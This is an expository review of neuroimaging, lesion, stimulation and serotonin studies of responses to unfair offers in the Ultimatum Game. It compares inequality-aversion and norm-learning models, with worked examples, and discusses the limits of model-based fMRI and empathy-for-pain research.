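Later scans have confirmed the basic response to unfair offers. *Testosterone Administration Related Differences in Brain Activation during the Ultimatum Game* reports activity in the insula, cingulate, lateral frontal cortex and caudate (part of the striatum) in 68 people, with strict correction for the number of places tested. The strongest response was on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, around the dACC, rather than in the insula. Individual studies can still miss most of this activity. In *Neural correlates of decision making after unfair treatment*, only 20 voxels in the right anterior insula responded more to unfair offers, and only at a lenient threshold.

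Most of these experiments allow two comparisons. One subtracts brain activity during fair offers from activity during unfair ones, to show the response to the offer. The other subtracts activity during accepted unfair offers from activity during refused ones, to show the activity that accompanies the decision. The second is harder to interpret because refused offers are usually also less fair than accepted ones. Timing doesn't cleanly separate the response to the offer from the decision either, since people may decide as soon as they see the offer.

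Meta-analyses have pooled studies of both comparisons. The first, in 2014, covered 11 studies with 282 participants. *Brain responses to self- and other- unfairness under resource distribution context* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2024) separated unfairness toward the participant from unfairness toward someone else. The largest dataset, in *Does unfairness evoke anger or disgust?* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), combines imaging studies with 3,266 participants in total, including studies of anger and disgust.

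| Meta-analysis | Receiving an unfair offer | Deciding to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 analysis | Anterior insula, anterior cingulate, supplementary motor area, cerebellum | Anterior cingulate, supplementary motor area, putamen |
| Li and colleagues, unfairness to oneself | Anterior insula, dACC, right DLPFC | Left anterior insula, striatum |
| Gan, Zhang and colleagues | Insula, cingulate and frontal regions | Dorsal striatum |

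All three meta-analyses found activity in the insula and cingulate when people received unfair offers. For refusals, the most consistent region was the striatum, whose upper (dorsal) part includes the putamen. Only one of the three found the insula for refusals, although Sanfey and colleagues had made it central to the decision. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be, because meta-analyses of the same game draw on many of the same experiments.

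Activity in the striatum could mean that people enjoy punishing an unfair proposer, as in Poldrack's example of punishing cheats, or that refusing money takes more effort to initiate than accepting it, since the striatum also helps select and start actions. *Brain responses to social punishment* (Zinchenko, 2019) covered a broader set of tasks and found no consistent activity in the striatum. It pooled 17 articles with 383 participants, covering the Ultimatum Game, punishment by bystanders, judgments of criminal cases and reactions to social rejection. Activity was consistent across studies in two frontal areas and in the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beside the insula. The claustrum activity may have come from the insula, since activation peaks are only accurate to within several millimeters. The analysis found no consistent activity in the cingulate either, and Zinchenko suggests that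 the cingulate helps to detect a violation rather than to decide on the punishment. The mixture of tasks could also explain the lack of consistent activity in the striatum and cingulate.

### What the insula response stands for

If the insula response were anger at being cheated, it should weaken when someone else is the victim. Corradi-Dell'Acqua, Civai and colleagues (2013) tested this in 23 people in *Disentangling self- and fairness-related neural mechanisms involved in the ultimatum game*. On some trials, responders decided whether to accept an offer of 1 to 5 euros out of 10 for themselves. On others, they decided on behalf of a stranger, and their answer didn't affect their own pay. On control trials, the computer gave away the same amounts without splitting anything. Proposers would see the answers only at the end, so refusing an offer couldn't teach them to offer more.

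People refused unfair offers on a stranger's behalf as often as they did for themselves, and the left anterior insula was more active during both kinds of refusal. An area at the front of the medial prefrontal cortex responded to unfair splits only when the person deciding was the victim. Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues concluded that the insula reacts to unfairness whoever suffers it, while the medial area processes the feeling of being the target. Earlier skin-conductance recordings were consistent with this distinction, as people showed more arousal at offers made to themselves but did not refuse them more often.

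This experiment separated refusal from offer size better than most, because its analysis adjusted for the amount offered when comparing refused with accepted offers. But the insula result only just passed the correction for multiple tests, even with the search restricted to regions chosen in advance. The cluster had 111 voxels, and the correction required more than 109. The results of Li and colleagues' meta-analysis are partly consistent with this experiment. They found insula and dACC activity for unfairness toward both the participant and others, but it was stronger when the participant was the victim. When people were responding to unfairness toward others, they found activity in the left DLPFC and thalamus rather than the insula.

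In Byrnes's model, a low offer might hurt because the responder takes it as a sign of contempt. That can't be the whole reason people refuse low offers if they refuse equally often on a stranger's behalf. Sympathy for the stranger doesn't explain those refusals well either, because refusing leaves the stranger with nothing. A wish to see the unfair proposer lose money would fit both cases, and so would a general dislike of unfair splits.

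#### When refusing punishes nobody

The impunity game changes one rule of the Ultimatum Game. The proposer keeps their share even if the responder refuses and gets nothing. If the offer is 2 out of 10, accepting leaves the proposer with 8 and the responder with 2, while refusing leaves them with 8 and 0. Refusing costs the responder money and widens the gap, so an agent that values money and dislikes unequal splits should always accept.

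In *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game*, Takagishi, Takahashi and colleagues (2009) scanned 15 students playing a game in which refusing an offer forfeits the responder's share but leaves the proposer's intact. The students refused about 45% of unfair offers. The right anterior insula and dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) were active when they refused, and students with more insula activity refused more often (a correlation of 0.62). Takagishi and colleagues concluded that the insula response reflects emotion rather than a preference for equal outcomes.

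The brain evidence for this is weak. The insula cluster had ten voxels, the smallest size the researchers would report, and they made no correction for testing thousands of voxels. Their main analysis compared seeing an offer with waiting for one, rather than unfair offers with fair ones. The experiment also doesn't fully support the conclusion. The students can't have been refusing in order to make the outcome more equal, but the insula could still have been responding to the inequality, whether or not the student could change it.

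In a better test, reported in *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes of Fairness-Related Decision Making* (2015), Cheng, Zheng and colleagues had 32 people play the Ultimatum Game and the impunity game in random order, with 36 rounds of each and a different proposer every round. They refused about 63% of unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game and 43% in the impunity game. In both games, the anterior insula and dACC responded more to unfair offers than to fair ones, and more to refused offers than to accepted ones.

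So the insula response doesn't depend on being able to punish. More insula activity doesn't always come with more refusals either, since activity was higher overall in the impunity game, where people refused less. In the Ultimatum Game, people whose insula responded more strongly to unfairness refused more often. Cheng and colleagues found no such link in the impunity game, although they had twice as many participants as Takagishi and colleagues.

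How often people refuse in the impunity game also depends on how the experimenter describes it. Cheng and colleagues note that an early version, which asked people only to choose between two payoffs, produced no refusals. Refusals appeared in versions that used the words "accept" and "reject", perhaps because those words make people think about whether they are putting up with an insult. In Cheng's version the proposer would learn of the refusal, so refusing could also have been a way to send a message or protect a reputation. However, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues had reported in 2009 that people refuse unfair offers even when the proposer never finds out.

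#### Surprise, anger or disgust?

Part of the disagreement may come from treating the anterior insula as one region. *The role of the anterior insula in social norm compliance and enforcement* (Bellucci, Feng and colleagues, 2018) pooled studies of the Ultimatum Game and the trust game, in which one player hands money to another and hopes to get some back. An upper and a lower part of the right anterior insula responded in both games. The upper part belonged to a network associated with thinking, and the lower part to one associated with emotion. Bellucci and colleagues propose that the upper part helps generate the expectation that others will follow a norm, while the lower part produces the unpleasant feeling that motivates punishment.

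Several of the best-documented responses seem to be in the upper (dorsal) part of the anterior insula. The small study that found just 20 voxels labeled them "dorsal" anterior insula. The right insula peaks in the 68-person sample, in Cheng's experiment and in Corradi-Dell'Acqua's comparison of unfair splits with gifts are all within about six millimeters of that spot. Chang and colleagues found this part of the insula active in nearly every goal-directed task, so its activity is poor evidence of an emotion.

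Comparing unfairness with specific emotions hasn't settled what the insula's response means. In the meta-analysis by Gan, Zhang and colleagues, unfairness overlapped with both anger and disgust in the anterior and middle insula, and with disgust in two further frontal regions. Disgust by itself involved the amygdala and visual areas, while anger involved the middle cingulate and thalamus. Gan, Zhang and colleagues interpret the overlap as a shared emotional foundation, but the same overlap would appear if the insula responded to anything important and unpleasant.

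Making people feel disgusted beforehand only slightly increases how often they refuse offers. In *Negative incidental emotions augment fairness sensitivity*, 83 people refused 36% of offers after a disgust prompt, 35% after a sad one and 33% after a neutral one. The refusal rate after the disgust prompt differed reliably from the rate after the neutral prompt, but not from the rate after the sad one.

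A brain signature offers a more specific test than overlapping regions. In *A neurofunctional signature of subjective disgust generalizes to oral distaste and socio-moral contexts* (2024), Gan, Zhou and colleagues built one for disgust. They showed 78 people more or less disgusting pictures, trained an algorithm to predict each person's disgust ratings from activity across the whole brain, and confirmed the result in 30 new people. The signature generalized to unpleasant tastes in another 30 people. It also generalized to unfair offers in 43 people who each received 20 offers in the Ultimatum Game, ranging from an even split of 100 yuan to 2.5 yuan for the responder.

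This is better evidence of disgust than insula activity is. Gan, Zhou and colleagues write in *Rotten to the core*, their summary of the work, that no single region predicted disgust as well as the whole-brain pattern. But the total was always 100 yuan, so a less fair offer was also a smaller payment, and the signature may have been responding to disappointment about the money. The signature also partly resembles existing ones for fear and for general negative feeling, though each predicts its own target best.

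Another study casts doubt on the idea that disgust tracks moral violations in general. Hopp, Youk and colleagues, in *A sensitive and specific neural signature robustly predicts graded computations of moral wrongness*, scanned people as they read short descriptions of wrongdoing and rated how wrong each was. The table shows how well three brain signatures predicted those ratings in groups whose scans the researchers had not used to train the moral-wrongness signature. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

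| Signature | Correlation with wrongness ratings, three groups |
|---|---|
| Moral wrongness | 0.42 to 0.60 |
| General negative feeling | 0.16 to 0.32 |
| Disgust | 0.05 to 0.13 |

The disgust signature did worst in every group. People might still feel disgust when they receive an unfair offer themselves, which is different from reading about a stranger's misdeed. But if disgust rises with unfairness and barely rises with wrongness, an agent's designer can't treat it as a general sign that someone has broken a norm.

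### Interventions

The magnetic stimulation result fits least well with Sanfey and colleagues' original interpretation. If the DLPFC held the goal of earning money, disrupting it should make people refuse more unfair offers. Knoch and colleagues (2006), in *Diminishing Reciprocal Fairness by Disrupting the Right Prefrontal Cortex*, found that disrupting the right DLPFC instead made people substantially less willing to refuse unfair offers, while disrupting the left did not. They applied repeated low-frequency magnetic pulses, which temporarily disrupt the cortex underneath. According to Science News, in *Right brain area linked to fairness*, the study had 52 adults, 36 of whom received pulses on the right or left side, and each game had a pot of about $16.

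People with a disrupted right DLPFC still judged the offers to be very unfair, but they seem to have become less able to act on that judgment when money was at stake. The 2015 meta-analysis *Neural signatures of fairness-related normative decision making in the ultimatum game* takes a similar view, in which the right DLPFC overrides self-interest and the left DLPFC helps restrain the urge to punish. Scans don't match this division neatly. In Cheng's experiment, both sides of the DLPFC were more active when people refused unfair offers than when they accepted them, but only when refusing could punish the proposer.

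Other experiments have replicated the drop in refusals. In *Studying the Neurobiology of Social Interaction with Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, Knoch, Nitsche and colleagues (2007) produced it with a weak electric current through the scalp instead of magnetic pulses. Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite two more stimulation experiments with the same result, from 2005 and 2011. Knoch was an author of all but the 2005 one. In the 2011 experiment, disrupting the right DLPFC also changed activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, so the effect can't be assigned to the DLPFC alone. Brüne, Scheele and colleagues (2012) report in *Empathy moderates the effect of repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation* that the effect also depends on how empathic the person is.

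Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex has the opposite effect. Koenigs and Tranel reported in 2007 that patients with such damage refused unfair offers more often than comparison groups, and suggested that the patients had trouble controlling their anger. This result is hard to reconcile with the 2015 meta-analysis, which groups this region with the insula as a source of the motivation to punish, because damage to such a source should make people refuse less often.

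This finding doesn't fit a simple explanation based on emotion either. *The role of social cognition in decision making* notes that patients with this kind of damage generally have reduced emotional responses and, in hypothetical dilemmas, are more willing to harm one person to save several. A lack of emotion might explain their choices in the dilemmas, but not why they refuse more unfair offers.

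A 2009 follow-up by Moretti and colleagues found the increase in refusals only under some conditions and did not support the original explanation. According to Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues, the patients refused more often only when the offer was an abstract sum that they would receive later. When the banknotes were on the table, the difference disappeared. The patients may therefore have had trouble imagining what the money was worth to them. That fits the scans by Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which part of the ventromedial cortex responded more as the responder's own gift grew larger.

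The third kind of intervention lowers serotonin, a chemical messenger involved in controlling impulses and emotions, for a few hours by depleting tryptophan, the nutrient from which the body makes it. Crockett and colleagues found in 2008 that people refused more unfair offers after this treatment. *Tryptophan supplementation and the response to unfairness in healthy volunteers* (Cerit, Schuur and colleagues, 2015) reports that, in another study, people refused fewer unfair offers after a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin levels between neurons.

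Cerit and colleagues then tried to lower refusals with extra tryptophan. In a double-blind trial, they gave 47 volunteers either 2.8 grams a day or a placebo for six days. The supplement had no significant effect, and the trend was toward more refusals. More serotonin therefore doesn't reliably make people more accepting, though this doesn't refute the depletion result, since six days of a supplement may affect the brain differently from a few hours of depletion.

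Low serotonin seems to affect more than responses to unfair offers. Bengart, Gruendler and Vogt (2021), in *Acute tryptophan depletion in healthy subjects increases preferences for negative reciprocity*, found that lowering serotonin made people more inclined to answer expected aggression with aggression in a game of conflict. *Serotonin depletion amplifies distinct human social emotions*, a double-blind study of 73 people, found that depletion strengthened emotional reactions to imagined scenes of unjust harm. It increased guilt in highly empathic people and annoyance in people with more psychopathic traits. Serotonin acts throughout the brain, so none of these experiments shows which step between an offer and a refusal it changes.

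### What to ask of an agent

Refusals are the most reliable finding for a model to reproduce. An agent should accept nearly all even splits and refuse roughly half of offers of 20%, with more refusals as offers get worse. It should refuse less often when a computer makes the offer, a difference that *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability and anger* describes as established. In the impunity game, it should refuse less often than in the Ultimatum Game but still sometimes refuse, provided that the instructions present the choice as accepting or rejecting. These impunity-game refusals rule out the agent whose only social motive is a penalty for unequal splits, at least if it calculates correctly. The agent with a learned concern for its reputation could still refuse there if refusing had become a habit.

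The agent should have an internal signal that is higher for unfair offers than for fair ones, whether or not refusing would punish the proposer. This signal should not determine the decision by itself, because Cheng's participants had more insula activity in the game where they refused less often.

The stimulation experiments suggest that weakening the part of the agent that turns its evaluation into a refusal should make it accept more low offers while still classifying them as unfair. The predicted increase in acceptance is well supported, but the prediction that its judgment won't change rests mainly on Knoch's 2006 experiment, so a designer should give it less weight.

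It is too early to require an agent to have a component for disgust or anger, a contest between an "insula" and a "DLPFC", or a counterpart of serotonin. The internal signal is also still easy to reproduce, since surprise at low offers alone could produce it in both games.

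## Can brain signals tell rival explanations of fairness apart?

Unfair offers activate the anterior insula more than fair ones, but several things increase when an offer is unfair. The gap between the two players' shares is larger, and the gap between the offer and what the responder expected is usually larger too. To find out which of these a brain region's activity tracks, researchers write each explanation as a formula, calculate its value for every offer, and compare those values with the activity.

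### Two formulas for the same refusal

The best-known formula for disliking inequality comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who published it in 1999. If *x* is the responder's share and *y* is the proposer's, the value of accepting (its utility) is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

The term max(y − x, 0) equals y − x when that is positive and zero otherwise, so only one penalty applies at a time. The weight α is how much the responder minds having less than the proposer, and β is how much they mind having more. Refusing has a utility of zero, so the responder should accept whenever U is positive. Suppose the pot is 10 and α is 0.5. An offer of 3 leaves a gap of 4, so U = 3 − 2 = 1 and the responder accepts. An offer of 2 leaves a gap of 6, so U = 2 − 3 = −1 and the responder refuses.

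A norm model replaces the proposer's share with an expectation, *E*, which is what the responder has come to regard as a normal offer:

U = x − α × max(E − x, 0) − β × max(x − E, 0)

The difference x − E is the norm prediction error. After each offer, the responder moves the expectation part of the way toward it:

new E = old E + r × (x − old E)

The learning rate *r* is between 0 and 1. If the responder expects 5 and *r* is 0.2, an offer of 2 lowers the expectation to 4.4.

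For offers up to 5 from a pot of 10, a norm responder who starts out expecting 5 and never learns is identical to a Fehr-Schmidt responder with half the α, because the gap between the shares is exactly twice the offer's distance from an even split. The theories differ in whether the standard of comparison changes with experience.

### Ten offers

Two hypothetical responders, Ida and Nora, receive the same ten offers from a pot of 10. Ida dislikes inequality and has an α of 0.5. Nora compares offers with a norm. Her α is 1, her expectation starts at 5, and her learning rate is 0.2. Neither minds getting more than the standard, so β is zero for both.

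| Offer | Ida's penalty | Nora's expectation | Nora's penalty | Ida's choice | Nora's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | accept | accept |
| 2 | 3 | 5.0 | 3.0 | refuse | refuse |
| 5 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | accept | accept |
| 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | accept | accept |
| 3 | 2 | 4.4 | 1.4 | accept | accept |
| 3 | 2 | 4.1 | 1.1 | accept | accept |
| 3 | 2 | 3.9 | 0.9 | accept | accept |
| 3 | 2 | 3.7 | 0.7 | accept | accept |
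| 2 | 3 | 3.6 | 1.6 | refuse | accept |
| 2 | 3 | 3.3 | 1.3 | refuse | accept |

Ida and Nora make the same choices for eight rounds. Both accept during the run of 3s, but Ida's penalty stays at 2 while Nora's falls by half. Their choices differ only when the offer drops to 2, which Nora refused in the second round but now accepts. If the experiment had ended after the 3s, we could have told them apart only by measuring the penalty.

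Real people are less consistent, so modelers convert utility into a probability:

P(accept) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/τ))

Here the temperature τ sets how random the choices are. With τ at 1, Ida accepts an offer of 3 about 73% of the time, and by the eighth round Nora accepts it about 91% of the time. Seeing someone accept that offer therefore favors Nora's model by a factor of only about 1.2.

A brain signal that fades over the run of 3s wouldn't show which explanation is right either, because brain responses to anything repeated often fade. Giving other responders a run of generous offers before the 3s would help. A 3 should then bother people like Nora more, while people like Ida should react as usual.

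### Looking for a quantity in the scanner

In model-based fMRI, researchers look for brain activity that varies with a quantity like Nora's penalty. They first fit the model to each person's choices by trying many values of α, β and τ and keeping the combination that makes those choices most probable. They then use the fitted model to calculate the quantity for every trial, such as 1.4, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7 for the run of 3s.

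The BOLD signal is slow, so the researcher replaces each number with a standard BOLD-shaped curve of that height and adds the curves together. The sum, called a regressor, is the signal expected from a voxel that followed the penalty perfectly. A regression then estimates how steeply each real voxel's signal rises with the regressor. If a voxel's slopes differ reliably from zero across participants, the researcher reports that the voxel tracks the penalty.

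Xiang, Lohrenz and Montague (2013), in *Computational Substrates of Norms and Their Violations during Social Exchange*, combined this method with training that changed what people expected. They scanned 127 responders who each received 60 offers from a pot of $20, supposedly from a new partner every time. The experimenters drew the offers at random around an average of $4 (low), $8 (medium) or $12 (high). One group of 34 people first received 30 low offers, another group of 31 first received 30 high offers, and both groups then received 30 medium ones. Two other groups received medium offers first, then high or low ones.

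In the second half, the low-trained and high-trained groups received offers from the same distribution. An $8 offer leaves the same $4 gap whatever came before it, so the Fehr-Schmidt formula predicts equal refusals in both groups. The norm model predicts a large difference. Xiang and colleagues assumed that everyone initially expected $10 and gave each new offer less weight than the last, from 1/5 for the first to 1/34 for the thirtieth. If every training offer had been equal to its group's average, the low-trained group would have come to expect about $4.70 and the high-trained group about $11.80. An $8 offer would then be $3.30 better than the low-trained group expected and $3.80 worse than the high-trained group expected.

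The low-trained group refused offers of $6 to $8 less often and felt happier about them. Xiang and colleagues concluded that a fixed dislike of inequality can't explain fairness decisions, and the behavior alone is convincing evidence for this. It doesn't rule out a dislike of inequality, since someone could dislike both inequality and violations of a norm. Xiang and colleagues report how well the norm model fitted people's choices but don't compare it with a fitted Fehr-Schmidt model or a mixture of the two.

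The result suggests that 30 offers can shift the standard people use to judge fairness. If an innate drive is involved, it may produce the bad feeling when an offer falls below that standard, while the Learning Subsystem sets the standard itself.

#### What the insula followed

Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the neighboring orbitofrontal cortex rose with the norm prediction error, so it was higher when offers were better than expected. Activity in the same area also correlated with people's ratings of how they felt. Those ratings rose by about 0.6 points, on a nine-point scale from sad to happy, for each extra dollar above expectation.

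Activity in the anterior insula, by contrast, was lowest when offers were close to expectation and rose when they were either worse or better. It tracked what Xiang and colleagues call the variance prediction error, which is the squared prediction error minus the variance the person expected. If someone expects $8 with a variance of 2.25, offers of $5 and $11 both give a variance prediction error of 9 − 2.25 = 6.75.

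This makes the insula a poor match for Ida's or Nora's penalty, since both penalties are zero for generous offers. A responder who also disliked getting more than the norm would have a penalty for offers both above and below it, but few participants' choices showed that dislike. The simpler reading is that the insula responded to surprise. Xiang and colleagues suggest that it may also have reflected emotional arousal, which they didn't measure.

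The prefrontal signal is ambiguous too, because an offer above the norm is also more money than expected. Xiang and colleagues argue that an agent interested only in money would never refuse a positive offer, and their participants did. Those refusals show that the participants had some social motive, but not that the prefrontal signal reflected it. Giving the same trained responders the same amounts from a lottery would be a more direct test. The dACC result is another reason not to read brain activity as dislike, because the people whose choices were least sensitive to low offers had the strongest dACC response to them. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the conflict of accepting an offer one resents.

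### What happens after insula damage

If the insula only registers surprise, losing it might leave people's sense of fairness intact but make them slow to learn what is normal. *Necessary, Yet Dissociable Contributions of the Insular and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortices* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2015) found something like this. The researchers compared seven patients with insula damage and six with ventromedial prefrontal damage against 40 people with healthy brains and six with damage elsewhere in the brain. Everyone played the Ultimatum Game, and the researchers used a model to estimate how sensitive each person was to fairness and to departures from the norm, and how fast their norm adapted.

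The insula patients adapted unusually slowly but reacted more strongly than the control participants to offers that violated the norm. Slow adaptation would make Nora look like Ida. With a learning rate of 0.05 instead of 0.2, she would still expect about 4.5 at the ninth offer and would refuse the offer of 2.

The ventromedial patients adapted normally but were less sensitive to fairness and more willing to accept the most unfair offers. Koenigs and Tranel found the opposite in 2007, when patients with similar damage refused more offers. With six patients, it is hard to know whether the difference comes from the task, the exact location of the damage, or chance.

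A larger study also contradicts the insula result. Nitsch, Strenger and colleagues (2021), in *Lesion evidence for a causal role of the insula*, tested 30 stroke patients with insula damage and 30 without. The patients believed they were playing against a different real person each round, for a pot of €10.

| Offer | Insula patients who accepted | Other stroke patients who accepted |
|---|---|---|
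| €1 | 38% | 21% |
| €2 | 49% | 25% |
| €3 | 59% | 29% |
| €4 | 67% | 48% |
| €5 | 82% | 87% |

Nitsch and colleagues fitted a Fehr-Schmidt formula that included only the penalty for having less than the other player, and concluded that insula damage weakens the dislike of inequality. The slow adaptation that Gu and colleagues reported would have had the opposite effect on patients' choices. Because the offers averaged about €2.70, people with a normal learning rate should gradually have come to expect less and refuse fewer offers, while patients who adapted slowly should have kept refusing.

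The larger sample makes this the stronger evidence about behavior. Gu and colleagues found no difference in how often insula patients accepted offers, but Nitsch and colleagues calculated that a group of seven had only a 27% chance of revealing an effect as large as the one they found. But in the larger study, the insula patients had lost more brain tissue overall, often including part of the striatum, and people with more damage accepted more offers wherever the damage was. After adjustment for total damage, the difference in inequality aversion was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

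The fitted parameter also deserves some caution, because the Fehr-Schmidt formula described choices better than two simple alternatives in 23 of the 30 comparison patients but only 16 of the 30 insula patients. For the other 14, a low estimate of inequality aversion may partly reflect the formula's poor fit to their choices. Neither alternative included a learned expectation, so the study can't show whether the insula patients had stopped minding inequality or had a low standard from the start.

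### Why different models produce similar maps

The main objection to model-based fMRI is that a wrong model can produce a convincing brain map if its values rise and fall with those of the right one. Over the ten offers above, Ida's and Nora's penalties correlate at 0.83, even though the sequence includes a run of low offers meant to separate them. Over the first four offers, the correlation is 0.99. If activity in a region tracked inequality, a researcher who looked only for Nora's penalty would probably find that region anyway.

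Researchers can put both quantities into the same regression, which attributes to each only the part of the activity that the other can't explain. But with a correlation of 0.83, this requires roughly three times as much data to reach the same precision as with uncorrelated quantities.

The details of a model are even harder to check this way. If Nora's learning rate were 0.4 instead of 0.2, she would make the same ten choices, and her prediction errors at the two rates would correlate at 0.98. Activity that follows her prediction error is therefore almost no help in estimating how quickly she learns. But this also means a researcher can find a prediction error without estimating the learning rate well. Xiang and colleagues, for instance, calculated expectations using the same starting values for everybody.

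Published results show the same overlap. In *Strengths of social ties modulate brain computations for third-party punishment*, people could pay to punish someone for an unfair split, and their insula activity rose with the inequality of the split. *Humans use forward thinking to exploit social controllability* reports insula activity that tracked norm prediction errors. The peaks for these two quantities in the right insula are about eight millimeters apart, and researchers often blur their images by that much before analyzing them.

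The social controllability experiment is also relevant to a third explanation, concern for reputation. Activity in the insula and ventral striatum followed the norm error more strongly when responders' choices could influence later offers than when they couldn't. An agent that had learned to refuse for strategic reasons might show this pattern too. But people who can influence offers also tend to see different offers, so strategy may not fully explain the difference.

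### Errors in reward and errors in feeling

It is similarly hard to tell whether people refuse an offer because it is less money than they expected or because it *feels* worse than they expected. Heffner, Son and FeldmanHall (2021), in *Emotion Prediction Errors Guide Socially Adaptive Behavior*, measured both expectations directly instead of inferring them from a model. Before each offer, participants predicted how much they would get and marked on a grid how pleasant and how alert they expected to feel. After seeing the offer, they marked the grid again, then accepted or refused. Subtracting each prediction from its outcome gave separate errors for money, pleasantness and arousal.

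The four experiments had 1,016 participants in total and did not record brain activity. In the first, with 364 people, the errors in money and pleasantness were correlated at 0.80, but each helped predict refusals, and the error in pleasantness had the larger effect. A preregistered repeat with 228 people found the same pattern. In the third experiment, 73 people played a different game in which they could sometimes punish the proposer at no cost to themselves, and the two errors had effects of about the same size.

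The fourth experiment is the best evidence that the money error and the pleasantness error are separate quantities. It compared 205 people without significant symptoms of depression with 146 who had them. The weight on the money error was almost the same in both groups (1.41 and 1.43), while the weight on the pleasantness error was 2.08 in the first group and 0.94 in the second. If the two errors were noisy measures of one thing, depression would be unlikely to reduce the weight on only one of them.

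Which of the two errors better predicts refusals is less certain. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct neural computations scale the violation of expected reward and emotion*, scanned 43 people playing a version of the Ultimatum Game and found that money errors predicted refusals more strongly than emotion errors did.

EEG has separated the explanations somewhat more clearly. *Separable neural signals for reward and emotion prediction errors* (Heffner, Frömer and colleagues, 2025) recorded EEG while people learned how their partners behaved. The preprint, *Dissociable neural signals for reward and emotion prediction errors* (2024), had 41 participants in a repeated Ultimatum Game. Errors in predicting money were mostly associated with the feedback-related negativity, an early dip in voltage after an outcome. Errors in predicting emotion were more consistently associated with the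 P3b, a later positive wave that was also linked to people's next choices. These emotion errors mattered to choices mainly when people still knew little about a partner.

Vollberg, Stussi and colleagues (2025), in *Emotion and prediction errors*, question whether the emotion errors in this EEG study are really errors. When the analysis included both the feeling itself and its difference from the predicted feeling, only the feeling itself predicted choices. For money, both the amount and the error predicted choices. Ratings and errors are hard to separate. If a person predicts a 5 for pleasantness every round, the error is just the rating minus 5 and carries the same information. People may also rate an offer as unpleasant partly because it disappointed them, so the rating may already include the error. Vollberg and colleagues add that the P3b followed the size of the emotion error and not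 its direction. Like the insula response in Xiang's experiment, it may have reflected surprise whether the outcome was better or worse than predicted.

Vollberg and colleagues note that the fMRI scans by Xu and colleagues showed different patterns across the whole brain for emotion errors and reward errors, but no pattern that could be used to detect the emotion errors themselves.

### Choosing offers that separate the models

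A better choice of offers can pull the rival quantities apart. Four combinations of expectation and offer are enough to make Ida's and Nora's penalties completely uncorrelated:

| Expected offer | Actual offer | Ida's penalty | Nora's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Both responders would accept all four offers, so refusing can't account for any difference in brain activity. The experimenter could set their expectations by training them, as Xiang and colleagues did, or by telling them what a group of proposers usually offers.

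Two rival explanations would remain. The first is that a brain region responds only to the amount of money, which would look like a response to inequality because Ida's penalties are larger when she is offered less. Changing the size of the pot separates the two, since 3 is an even split of 6 but not of 10. The second is that a region responds to surprise. All four offers fall short of what Nora expects, so her penalty equals the size of her surprise. Adding an offer of 4 when she expects 3 separates these, because she is surprised but has no penalty.

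In *Single-trial modeling separates multiple overlapping prediction errors during reward processing*, Hoy, Steiner and Knight (2021) recorded EEG during a nonsocial timing task in which they separately varied whether an outcome was good or bad, how large it was and how probable it was. When they analyzed good and bad outcomes separately, they found two overlapping responses to how far an outcome was from what was expected, regardless of whether it was better or worse. Together, these responses had first looked like a single signal that tracked whether the outcome was better or worse than expected.

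## Does watching someone in pain use the observer's own pain system?

Byrnes's circuit depends on a predictor that learns from the observer's own displeasure and later responds to somebody else's. Pain is well suited to testing for this reuse because experimenters can cause it on demand, adjust its strength and show it happening to another person.

Tania Singer and colleagues (2004) reported the first imaging experiment of this kind in *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain*. They scanned volunteers while they either received a painful stimulus or saw a signal that a loved one in the same room was receiving a similar one. Both situations activated the anterior insula and the front part of the anterior cingulate, along with the brainstem and cerebellum. People with higher empathy scores had more activity in the insula and cingulate. The posterior insula,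 the sensorimotor cortex and a part of the cingulate further back responded only to the volunteers' own pain. Singer and colleagues concluded that empathy involves the unpleasantness of pain but not the bodily sensation.

Claus Lamm and colleagues found the same overlap in the anterior insula and cingulate when they pooled many such experiments in 2011. In 2020, Fallon, Roberts and Stancak drew on 39 studies of observed pain, with 1,112 participants, for *Shared and distinct functional networks for empathy and pain processing*. Many researchers took the overlap to mean that people understand another person's pain by partly experiencing it themselves.

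The overlap is weak evidence that watching someone in pain uses the observer's own pain system, because the anterior insula and dACC are active in so many tasks. Also, some neurons in a voxel could respond to felt pain and others to observed pain. Activity in the two regions seems to be linked to different brain areas when people feel pain than when they see it. According to the review *Neural Mechanisms With Respect to Different Paradigms and Relevant Regulatory Factors*, the anterior insula's activity is more closely linked to the midbrain during felt pain, and to the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in thinking about other minds, during observed pain.

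### One signature for each kind of pain

Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, tested whether a brain signature that predicts how much pain a person feels also predicts how much pain that person sees in someone else. This is a stricter test than asking whether brain responses to felt and observed pain overlap.

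Their main study had 28 participants. In one session, a heated plate on the left forearm or foot reached 46, 47 or 48°C. In a session on another day, participants looked at pictures of mildly, moderately or badly injured hands and feet. Each stimulus lasted 11 seconds, and participants then rated the pain. For the pictures, they had to imagine the injury happening to them and rate how much it would hurt. Average ratings were almost the same in the two sessions.

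Researchers had already trained the signature for felt pain, called the Neurologic Pain Signature, on painful heat. Krishnan and colleagues trained a new one for observed pain, the Vicarious Pain Signature, and always tested it on a person whose data they had left out of the training. The table gives the percentage of participants whose score was higher for the strongest stimuli than for the weakest. Guessing would give 50%.

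| Signature | Felt pain, high against low | Observed pain, high against low |
|---|---|---|
| Felt pain | 100% | 32% |
| Observed pain | 64% | 100% |

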